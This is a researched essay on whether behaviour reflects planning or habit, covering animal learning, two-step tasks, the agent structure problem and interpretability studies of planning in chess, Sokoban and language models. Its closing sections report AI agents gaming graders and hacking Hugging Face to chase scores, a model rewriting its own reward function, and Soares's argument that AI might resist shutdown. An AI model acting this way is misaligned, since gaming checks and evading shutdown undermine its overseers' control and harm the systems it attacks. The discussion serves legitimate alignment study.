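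Repetition alone doesn't explain habit, though, because rats that chose between actions leading to different foods kept adjusting even after long training. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, looked for the same effect in 42 children aged three and four. Touching a red butterfly on a screen played clips from one cartoon, and touching a green one played clips from another. Half the children saw both butterflies on every trial, and the rest saw one at a time. The children then watched three clips from one of the cartoons five times, enough to bore them with it.

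In the final minute, both butterflies appeared but neither played anything. Children who had been able to choose now preferred the butterfly for the cartoon they hadn't just watched. The others showed no such preference, although they had seen about as many clips of each cartoon. Klossek and colleagues say this is because the training schedules produced different kinds of learning. But training had lasted only about six minutes, which is very little time to form a strong habit. The children who saw one butterfly at a time may never have learned which cartoon went with which butterfly, since they didn't need to know.

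Researchers have found it even harder to instil habits in adults. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues in which people pressed keys to earn M&M's and Fritos. Some practised for one session and others for six sessions over three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough of it. Afterwards, the one-session group pressed less for that snack, while the six-session group kept pressing for it.

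Later experiments didn't reproduce this result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to produce habits through practice, including attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. Two later teams also failed, one working at several sites and the other using a brain scanner, as Tricomi had. In both studies, most participants hadn't cut back, whether they had practiced for one day or three. Both teams suggested that a single day might be enough to form a habit.

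Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a more ordinary explanation. The participants knew they wouldn't have to eat the snacks during the test, so they could keep earning them for later, or press keys because they were bored. In the researchers' own experiment, 107 students worked for money, and then one of the outcomes began to cost them money. Three days of practice produced no more habit than one. Most people adjusted, and those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the change. Like the thirsty rats, some people in the earlier experiments probably kept pressing because they still wanted the result.

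The belief test gives the same result. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) had 50 students press keys for coins in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. During training, pressing in a given second paid out 60 per cent of the time, and not pressing never did. During the test, pressing still paid out 60 per cent of the time, but not pressing paid out 90 per cent. Psychologists measure the link between an action and its outcome by subtracting the chance of the outcome without the action from the chance with it, so here the link went from 0.6 to −0.3.

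The students had practised one key for 24 two-minute blocks and another for six. The share of seconds in which they pressed fell from about 90 per cent for both keys to 38 per cent for the well-practised key and 36 per cent for the other. Two further experiments also found no effect of practice.

People do have habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which people under time pressure make a practised response that is no longer right, but respond correctly when they have longer to prepare. So practice may build a habit that foresight normally overrides, and a test with no time limit would miss it. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* suggests that habits may also need weeks or months of repetition instead of three days. It adds that researchers haven't always reproduced the effect in animals either.

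### Learning the route before there is a reason to take it

Long before these experiments, psychologists disagreed about what a rat learns in a maze. Some thought it learns only to respond to each junction with a particular turn, a view the psychologist Edward Tolman opposed. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, supporters of this view liked to compare the brain to a telephone switchboard, connecting incoming signals to outgoing movements.

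In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik put three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end and another never did. The third group found none for ten days, then found some on day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* shows that by day 12 this group was doing as well as the rats that had found food every day, even though it had found food only once and they had found it 11 times. According to Ormrod (2008), it went on to do better than they did. Tolman called this latent learning, because the rats had learned the maze without showing it.

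But the rats without food had improved a little, and *Tell me why* suggests that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward. Someone who believed only in habits could argue that this reward had already taught the rats the right turns and that food merely gave them a reason to hurry. The devaluation experiments are harder to explain this way, because the rats in them stopped working for one particular food.

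Even if the rats knew the maze, they may not have had anything like a map of it. Tolman later reported that rats whose usual path was blocked took a new one pointing towards the food. But *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis by Duvelle and Grieves, found that this result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of rats taking such shortcuts.

A chimpanzee called Julia gave more direct evidence of working out a route. In the 1960s the zoologist Döhl gave her locked boxes with transparent lids, so she could see what was inside. Most contained a key to another box. Julia first had to choose between two keys, one that led through a series of boxes to food and one that led to an empty box. She learned to choose correctly even when the series was five boxes long.

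Döhl changed the arrangement, so no key was always the right one and a habit of picking a particular key wouldn't have helped. The obvious way to solve the problem is to work backwards from the box with the food, finding the key that opens it, then the key to the box containing that key, and so on to the start. But we can't tell from Julia's choices alone whether she worked backwards or forwards, and she was a single animal with a great deal of practice.

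Other apes have shown more modest planning. Voelter and Call (2014) gave 12 great apes and 24 children an upright maze in which they had to move a reward down through gaps while avoiding traps. Younger apes and five-year-olds planned up to two steps ahead. But orangutans and bonobos did poorly when Tecwyn (2013) required them to set a series of paddles before the food moved. So an ape that can plan two steps ahead may still be unable to plan a whole route before it starts.

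### One surprising trial

Training an animal, changing its food and then testing it once takes a long time and produces little data. With the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, researchers can instead look for signs of planning over hundreds of choices. The task contrasts *model-free* learning with *model-based* learning. A model-free learner tracks how much reward each action has brought, without learning where the action leads. A model-based learner also learns where actions lead and uses this to calculate which one to take.

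*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes a typical version. The player first chooses Left, which usually leads to a green screen, or Right, which usually leads to a yellow one. Each screen offers two more options, each with some chance of winning money. According to *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, each first choice leads to its usual screen 70 per cent of the time, and the chances of winning drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent.

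Suppose a player thinks the best option on each screen wins half the time. The player chooses Left, unexpectedly lands on yellow, and wins. A model-free learner credits the win to Left. It might raise its estimate for Left from 50 to 60 per cent and leave Right at 50, so it chooses Left again.

A model-based learner raises its estimate for the yellow screen to 60 per cent instead. Left still usually leads to green, so its chance of winning is now 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 60, or 53 per cent. Right's chance is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 60, or 57 per cent. The model-based learner therefore switches to Right, although it has just won by choosing Left.

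| After choosing Left | Model-free learner's next choice | Model-based learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Green (usual), win | Left | Left |
| Green (usual), no win | Right | Right |
| Yellow (rare), win | Left | Right |
| Yellow (rare), no win | Right | Left |

Only the rare trials separate foresight from habit. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices fell between the patterns expected from each, as if people used both kinds of learning.

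People who choose like model-free learners may still be able to plan, but might reasonably decide that it isn't worth the effort. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found in simulations that planning doesn't earn any more money on this task. The first choice matters most when one screen's best option wins 75 per cent of the time and the other's wins 25 per cent. Even then, the better first choice wins 60 per cent of the time and the worse one 40 per cent, and the difference is usually much smaller.

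### A habit that looks like a plan

The main criticism of the two-step task is that someone who chooses like a model-based learner may not be planning. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* argues that a model-free learner can produce the same choices if it distinguishes more situations.

For example, a learner might treat "I just won on yellow" as a different situation from "I just won on green". The chances of winning change slowly, so after a win on yellow, yellow will probably be good on the next trial too. Right usually leads to yellow, so Right wins more often after a win there. Over many trials, the learner can pick up the habit of choosing Right after any win on yellow from wins and losses alone. On the surprising trial above, it will switch to Right, as a planner would, without predicting where Right leads.

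The simplest precaution is to stop before people have had enough practice to develop such habits, but this yields less data. Researchers can also look for differences in brain activity, or change the task now and then so that Left usually leads to yellow and Right to green. After such a change, choosing Right after a win on yellow is a bad habit, which the learner has to replace by trial and error. A model-based learner only needs to notice where the buttons now lead. An even more elaborate habit that included clues about which arrangement is in force could also work, but it would be much harder to learn.

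### Changed rewards and changed routes

Some learners fall between the model-free and model-based kinds. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed one that stores a *successor representation*, which *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains. For each state, it records how much time the learner can expect to spend in every other state if it keeps choosing as it does now, with later visits counting for less. The learner finds the value of a state *x* by multiplying these figures by the rewards and adding up the results:

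V(x) = Σ M(x, y) r(y),

where M(x, y) is the discounted time the learner expects to spend in state *y* after starting from *x*, and r(y) is the reward there.

Momennejad and colleagues tested whether people learn in this way. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes such a test. Participants see two sequences of three pictures (A1, A2, A3 and B1, B2, B3). Suppose the first ends in £10 and the second in £1. If each further step reduces a reward's weight by a tenth, A3 has a weight of 0.81 as seen from A1. The value of A1 is therefore £8.10, and that of B1 is £0.81.

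Next, participants see only the later part of each sequence, starting from A2 and B2. In one condition, the rewards have swapped, so A3 now pays £1 and B3 pays £10. In the other condition, the pictures have swapped, so A2 leads to B3 and B2 leads to A3, but A3 still pays £10. Either way, B1 is now the better starting point. Finally, participants choose between A1 and B1, which they haven't seen since the change.

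| Learner | Rewards swapped | Routes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Still picks A1 | Still picks A1 |
| Successor representation | Switches to B1 | Still picks A1 |
| Model-based | Switches to B1 | Switches to B1 |

A learner with a successor representation handles the new rewards at once, because it only has to multiply the same stored weights by different amounts. The new routes are harder because, as *Reward Bases* explains, each move updates only the weights for the state the learner has just left. The learner corrects the weights for A2 when it passes through A2, but those for A1 stay the same until it starts from A1 again. Until then, it still expects A1 to lead to A3 and its £10.

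Momennejad and colleagues found that people often adjusted to both changes, but did better when the rewards had changed than when the routes had. This suggests that people combine planning with something like a successor representation. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* quotes Momennejad and colleagues' description of the successor representation as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". A learner that uses one has some foresight, since it chooses by predicting where it will end up, but it made those predictions earlier and they can go out of date.

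Such a learner could also behave like Tolman and Honzik's rats. While wandering the maze before it contained food, it would learn which places tend to follow which. Once it found food at the end, it could value every junction immediately. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* develops this idea and adds that what an animal learns depends on how it moved around beforehand. So latent learning is good evidence that rats store information about where paths lead, but weaker evidence that they work out a route when they need one.

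A planner that stores no long-range predictions could also adapt better to changed rewards than to changed routes, if it learns about rewards faster. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes simulations of such a planner, which learns about rewards three times as fast as it learns about routes.

Adding a reward without changing any routes can help to distinguish a planner from a successor representation. Suppose a driver always turns left at a junction because there is nothing worth visiting on the right, and then something valuable appears there. The roads are the same, so even a planner that is slow to learn routes will assign a higher value to trips through the junction. A successor representation based on the driver's usual choices gives almost no weight to the right-hand road, so the new reward hardly affects the value of a trip. But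 if the driver had learned the area by turning at random, the stored weights would include both roads, and the driver could pass this test too without planning a new route.

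## Does planned-looking behaviour mean there is a planner inside?

A stored table can produce the same choices as a planner, but the table must be enormous if there are many goals. Perhaps any system that does well in enough different situations, and is small enough to build, has to work out what to do. Agent theorists call the question of whether this is true the agent structure problem.

Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, asks whether a system is very likely to contain a world model and a search process if it robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a precise statement of the claim with a proof or disproof.

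Wentworth wants the world model and the search process to be separate components, like the map and the route-finder in navigation software. The world model must take in observations and answer the search process's queries. Because the claim is about what is inside a system, Wentworth does not count proofs about behaviour, such as Conant and Ashby's theorem, as support for it. The theorem of Richens and colleagues presumably would not count either, because a table of answers can satisfy it.

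### Why a planner might be hard to avoid

If planned-looking behaviour can be proved to imply an internal planner, Wentworth expects the proof to rely on compression. A map and a route-finder take up far less space than stored directions for every trip, so if training or evolution favours compact solutions, it should favour the map and the route-finder.

A commenter called Thane gave a more direct argument. To control something far away, a system has to control the chain of causes leading to it and offset everything else that affects it, which Thane thinks requires prediction. The system will also meet unfamiliar obstacles, so it needs a general way to use its world model to find new solutions. Thane's example is a thermostat that has to keep a room warm while a hostile civilisation tries to cool it.

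The first part of this argument is hasty, because a heater that keeps a running total of past errors can offset a steady heat loss without predicting anything. Thane also counts any internal process that offsets the world's effects in advance as a world model "by definition", but this doesn't show that the process is a separate component. The second part is stronger, because an enemy who cuts the power or steals the thermometer creates a problem that no correction to the heating can solve.

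### A planner with no separate world model

Alex Flint, whose definition of an optimizing system covers a ball in a valley, replied with a way to mix modelling and planning. Suppose a boat must cross a current that runs sideways at either 0 or 4 kilometres an hour, and the evidence fits the faster current three times as well. An ordinary planner would first conclude that the faster current has a 75 per cent chance. It would then steer to offset 3 kilometres an hour, which minimizes the average squared error.

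Flint's planner starts with any course. In each round, it picks one of the two currents at random and checks how well that current fits the evidence. It then nudges the course towards the best one for that current, with a bigger nudge for a better fit. After many rounds, the nudges balance at the same course, an offset of 3 kilometres an hour. But the planner never stores a belief about the current, so searching its memory would not reveal one.

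Flint concludes that for every agent with separate parts, there is another that reaches the same plan without them, so an effective agent doesn't need separate parts. This weakens Wentworth's claim less, because that claim is about what is likely, and the mixed version generally needs more computation. Flint adds that it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version always separates the parts. The mixed planner still has foresight, since each nudge depends on where the boat would end up in a particular current.

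### A virus, an exploit and a spreading species

Flint also suggested systems that seem to steer the world without either component. A virus can make most of a large population cough. A computer running a program that exploits a Linux flaw can wait 24 hours and then take over many other computers. An animal species can spread from one place and change every environment it reaches.

Another commenter replied that the first two are not robust. A vaccine can stop a virus that doesn't evolve, and a software update can stop the exploit, but an agent that could plan might look for another flaw. Someone else argued that the computer's programmer should count as part of the system, because a computer is very unlikely to contain such a program by chance. Flint answered that a heap of atoms is even less likely to form a programmer by chance.

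The species is a harder case, because natural selection can adapt it to new obstacles. The commenter who raised robustness thought natural selection has a world model and a planning process of a kind, but was uneasy about saying so. An animal's genes do carry information about past environments, but natural selection doesn't predict anything, so it isn't a planner in the sense used here.

Natural selection fails when it can reach a better design only by way of worse ones, so a strict enough standard of robustness would exclude it. But people also fail in hostile enough circumstances. Nobody has proposed a standard that excludes evolution and includes people, except by requiring foresight, which would make the claim true by definition.

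Flint's last example shows how a separate world model and search process might arise. A central computer builds robots that follow simple rules, and each day it makes more robots like the previous day's best. To speed this up, it learns from video to predict how well a set of rules will work, then searches for rules that it predicts will do well. The computer now has a clear world model and search process, but they only speed up the selection it was already doing. Flint suspects that separating the two is just one of several ways to organise information for action.

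### Still not a conjecture

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) describes what a theorem linking behaviour to agent structure might look like. Altair imagines running every possible policy in every environment of some kind, then discarding the policies that score too low or take too long to describe. The limit on length removes giant lookup tables. Altair would like a formula that gives the least "agent structure" a policy could have, based on its length, how long it has run and how well it has done.

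The environments have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a robot could get out of every one by always keeping to the left-hand wall. The main difficulty is that nobody has defined "agent structure" precisely enough to measure it. Altair therefore says the idea isn't even a conjecture yet, and would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

The later theorems, on lookup tables and on how much information control requires, limit what a successful policy can be, but they don't show that it has separate parts. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, a topic page last edited in March 2026, still presents the matter as a question, and *Agent structure problem*, a wiki page from Altair's research group, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture".

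### How to look for a plan inside a network

Researchers can also look inside particular networks. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small program that learns to predict something from these activations, such as a move the network will make later. If a probe works on the trained network but not on an untrained one, the trained network's activations probably contain that information.

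A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information it finds, or that the network plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the task needs no planning.

Interventions, in which researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the output, provide stronger evidence. In *activation patching*, researchers copy some activations from a run on one input into a run on another. They can also set activations to zero (*ablation*) or add a pattern that pushes the network towards some concept (*steering*).

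### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero's policy network without search. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one, White gives up a knight on the square g6, which makes sense only because White's rook can give checkmate on h4 after Black's pawn takes the knight.

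Leela has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In a middle layer, copying the activations for the square of the player's second move had, on average, an effect large enough to cut the correct first move's probability from 50 per cent to 13. Copying those for the most influential unrelated square would have cut it only to about 37.

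They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of its numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind in the network, would cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Other components follow the way a particular piece moves, such as the rook. Blocking what the components for the relevant piece could pick up from its future square had at least as large an effect in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. A probe could identify the player's second move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained network.

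This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult positions, but it comes from puzzles chosen to require look-ahead. The effects were also weaker when Black's reply didn't land on the same square as White's first move. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't test whether Leela compares several lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead as far as the player's fourth move, though the probe was much less accurate there. In 609 puzzles with two good first moves that Leela rated about equally, interfering with the second-move square of one line often made Leela favour the first move of the other, as we would expect if it weighs the two lines against each other. But Cruz says these experiments can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

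### Building a path in Sokoban

This version of Leela learned from moves that a search program had chosen, so its training data came from a planner. Another network learned to play Sokoban by trial and error, without a planner's moves to learn from, and its designers gave it no world model. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible.

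In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) required evidence that the network formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them before they would call it a planner. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it and from which direction the player would next step onto it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

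In some levels, the network first laid out an obvious but blocked path, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the plans improved as the network kept computing. During training, the network began to benefit from this extra time only once it had developed clear plans.

To test whether the plans control the player, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added activations that meant "never step here" along the short route and "step this way" at the start of the long one. The network then had to complete the long route itself. They did the same with routes for a box, and used random patterns of similar strength as a control. The table gives the percentage of levels the network solved by the long route.

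| Layer changed | Player's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network makes its plans. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations covering the board, and 59 of them hold parts of the planned path. For example, a high value on a square in one of the "right" channels means a box on that square will go right.

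The network starts paths at the boxes and the targets. Its weights then extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the paths meet. A wall produces negative values, which spread back along the path and erase it, so another path can replace it. If two good paths remain, the stronger one suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that cause this suppression, both paths stayed active.

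They also wiped what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. There are more path channels than that, but wiping a random 37 of them still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels.

So trial and error can produce a planner, though not quite the kind Wentworth describes. The weights that record where a push moves a box also extend the path, so part of the world model is built into the search. In that respect, the network resembles Flint's mixed planner more than navigation software with a separate map. It usually chooses short routes because short paths connect first, not because it stores a measure of length.

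### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found patterns inside the model for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" pattern changed both the rhyme and the words before it. The researchers also inserted the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" while the model wrote 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time and often changed the whole line to fit. For example, after a first line about moonlight, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". However, the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they studied, perhaps because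 their method missed some.

Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning when something inside it causes a particular later word and also shapes the words before it. A model that writes "The capital of Texas is Austin" probably isn't planning, even if it represents "Austin" internally from the word "Texas" onwards, because it would write "is" whatever the capital was.

By this standard, Hanna and Ameisen found simple planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after that is "accountant". The version with 14 billion parameters usually got such cases right, but did so less often when they suppressed its patterns for the coming noun. The smallest versions always produced "a".

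The same models handled rhyme differently, retrieving the sound from the first line when they were near the end of the second. Steering could change the rhyme, but the words before it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had. Hanna and Ameisen did find a few patterns that set up short phrases, such as "in the night", and these patterns were more common in larger models.

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, as rhyming also shows. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the larger models of three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They replaced those activations with ones from a couplet that rhymed differently. This changed the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in the other models, which got the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even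 at 70 billion parameters.

According to Ma and Rui, the earlier *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used steering to show that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters also rely on that last word. Even for Gemma, the experiment shows only where the model stores the rhyme, because it didn't test whether the rest of the line builds towards it. All these models can write a rhyming couplet, and a reader couldn't tell from the couplet which of them had planned it.

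### When look-ahead finds the move and loses the argument

A network can look ahead, find the right move and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that this often happens in the chess network Leela. They read off the move that Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, Leela ranked the winning move first at a middle layer but a different move first at the final layer.

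They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". Leela solved 23,601 other puzzles that met the same criteria. They included only puzzles in which Leela preferred each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so it could follow the winning line after the first move. About 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice. In 68 per cent of the puzzles, Leela instead chose a quiet move, one without an immediate threat or capture. Nearly half the solutions ended in checkmate, many of them on the player's second move.

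Leela was still looking ahead in the forgotten puzzles, and this raised the probability of the right move, but not by enough. Sandmann and colleagues found this by repeating Jenner and colleagues' tests on those puzzles. The square of the player's second move again had an unusually large effect. Setting the same single number to zero again made the correct move much less likely in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Probes correctly predicted the second move up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the solved puzzles.

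To find out what was working against it, they scored each layer's preferred moves for king safety and threats, using formulas from an old version of Stockfish. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the later ones increasingly favoured safe moves. They then steered the second-last layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles (about 6,200).

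The change also helped on an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles. Leela solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. Steering in random directions helped much less, so the improvement depends on what the pattern means, not just on disturbing the network.

Leela's training target doesn't explain the mistakes. Leela is trained to match the moves that a search program examines most, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it examined the correct move an average of 93.1 per cent of the time. They think Leela learned from ordinary games that safe moves are usually better, then applied this preference in rare positions where it is wrong. The last layer is useful in general. In a tournament, the full network was rated 2268, compared with 1670 for a version that stopped one layer earlier.

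Two results complicate this account. Steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved, so some of the improvement must come from a general preference for attacking moves, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices. And look-ahead may not have produced the middle-layer answer in every forgotten puzzle. In cases where look-ahead was clearly present and the right move still ranked first at the second-last layer, cutting the main connection displaced that move only 29.9 per cent of the time. In the rest, other connections or simpler rules may have supported it.

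Even so, Leela can look ahead, find the winning move and play something else, because foresight is only one influence on its choice. A test based only on its moves would have counted all 8,648 puzzles as failures of look-ahead.

### Could it all be rules of thumb?

A large collection of rules of thumb might produce much of the behaviour that looks planned. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and others that found networks can do arithmetic this way instead of using a general method. A chess network might similarly learn that a knight sacrifice tends to work when a rook can reach the edge of the board near the king. The rook's square would then affect the network's choice, and a probe could predict the rook's move, even though the network had only recognised a familiar arrangement.

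To tell the two apart, researchers need to change what the network predicts an action will lead to and see whether its choice changes to match. Jenner and colleagues came close to this by blocking information about what a piece could do from its future square. The effect was large for components that matched the piece and small for those that matched other pieces. A rule about familiar arrangements could explain this only if it also used information about what the piece would attack from a square it hadn't reached, which is part of what look-ahead does.

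The evidence from Sokoban is stronger, because Taufeeque and colleagues could read part of the method from the weights. The network applies the same path-extending rule at every square, so it doesn't need to have seen a particular route before. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying these weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 board. Bush and colleagues also gave examples of their network changing its plan when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, although walls never changed like this in training.

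Each step of the Sokoban method is a simple rule, such as "if the path goes right from here, mark the next square". So finding simple rules inside a network doesn't show that it isn't planning. It is planning if those rules combine to work out where an unfamiliar sequence of actions would lead. They clearly do this in Sokoban and probably do in some chess positions, and Cruz suggests testing this further on chess variants with slightly different rules.

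## Does an effective system need a clear target of its own?

Kelvin's tide predictor is useful only when someone else supplies a target, and a chatbot planning a person's holiday also works towards someone else's target. Nobody has settled how difficult a task can get before a system needs a target of its own. Novelty search got robots out of mazes without steering them towards the exit, but a maze is small, and there are far more ways to stray from what is useful in a task that takes months in the open world.

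### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

In 2023 the AI theorist Nate Soares argued that succeeding at long tasks and wanting things go together. He was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares thought this apparent lack of wants was more or less the same fact as the models of the time being bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects.

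He argues that any long task in the real world brings surprises, and that a system that drifts towards a different target after each one won't reliably reach its original target. If a project meets 50 obstacles and each has a 5 per cent chance of diverting the system for good, the system will still be on course at the end only 8 per cent of the time. If the chance is 1 per cent, that figure rises to 61 per cent.

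Soares says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. This definition is close to William James's test with the frog under the jar, and it implies nothing about the system's feelings or what is inside it. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk as though one did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

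Soares adds the qualification that the system need not want the task it was trained on. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Pursuing these usually led to descendants, so an alien watching might have concluded that humans were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The invention of contraception exposed the difference. Soares expects AI systems to end up with a similar mix of wants that merely coincided with success in training. If so, developers who tried to switch such a system off would be another obstacle for it to get around.

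### Is the argument a tautology?

Soares admits that the connection feels almost tautological to him. One commenter worked out that it strictly implies only that if a system reaches an outcome 90 per cent of the time, the events that defeat it have a combined probability of at most 10 per cent. That is equally true of a thermostat in a house where little disturbs it, so any conclusion about dangerous AI needs further assumptions.

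The range of obstacles a system can handle also matters. Soares thinks a chess engine shows some wanting, because it reaches checkmate whatever its opponent plays. Another commenter objected that the engine does nothing if someone flips the board over. Both are right, since the engine can respond to moves in the game but not to events outside it. A long project in the open world requires a system to handle a much wider range of obstacles than a long game does.

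A harder objection is about who controls the target. A language model can suggest good ways to achieve X, adapt them when something goes wrong, and do the same for Y when someone asks about Y instead. By Soares's definition, it seems to want X and then Y. But anyone can change what it wants by changing the prompt, whereas arguments that AI will resist correction depend on the AI having a target that people can't change so easily. The objector thought Soares was switching between these two senses of wanting. A defender replied that whether a system wants something is a separate question from whether people can see and change what it wants. That division seems clearer, but it means that success on long tasks doesn't by itself show whether people can see and change what a system wants.

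Another commenter predicted that AI would manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without "general, cross-situational goal-directedness", meaning goals that carry over from one situation to another. Most of the apparent agency would come from surrounding software that prompts the model to make a plan, criticise it and carry it out. The commenter gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that beat a random bookshop novel at least half the time in blind comparisons and, if so, an 85 per cent chance that a model about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it.

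The replier could not offer a measure of "tool-like" that Soares would accept, and another commenter thought the lack of such a measure accounted for almost all of the disagreement. So even a clear result on the novels would not have settled the main point.

Evidence from the agents of 2026 gives some support to both sides. The Claude agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem kept returning to their target after making wrong forecasts and abandoning routes, as Soares's argument requires. But people had set that target, and the agents could have done the work without any goal that lasted beyond it. Fable 5.1, by contrast, gave up on a technique known to work after a few bad results, which looks like the weakness Soares described.

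Many of the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 had impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that they kept pursuing a passing score, mainly by trying to learn how the scoring worked. This fits Soares's qualification well, because the agents persisted towards something other than the task as intended. It is weaker evidence of lasting goals, because the score was for the task each agent was doing at the time.

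### Does training on reward produce a system that wants reward?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a system trained with rewards does not, in general, aim for reward, a claim that *Two notions of a goal* also discusses. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. Suppose someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins at that moment, so the reward strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in view, grab it".

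Later the robot may work out what the button does, but it still has no obvious reason to seize the button. Pressing it would only make the robot press buttons more, and its training has shaped it to deal with rubbish. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward to completing the task when it can have only one.

Training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for a robot that wants reward, one that wants rubbish in bins, and one that heads for red things. A policy may not need any idea of reward. *Physics of RL* gives the extreme case of a model that memorises a good action for every training situation.

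This argument depends on how closely the reward matches the task. Suppose the grader gives the wrong verdict on five tasks in 100. A policy that aims to do the tasks properly scores 95, while one that aims to please the grader scores 100. If each round of training multiplied a policy's share by its score, the grader-pleasing policy could start a hundredth as common as the other and catch up in about 90 rounds. Real training is more complicated, and a bias towards simpler policies could instead favour the policy that aims to do the tasks properly.

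Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have a concept of reward from their training text, which later training with reward could strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward optimisation spontaneously. He distinguishes it from finding unintended solutions, such as writing a program that just prints the expected answers to its tests. An Anthropic experiment tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

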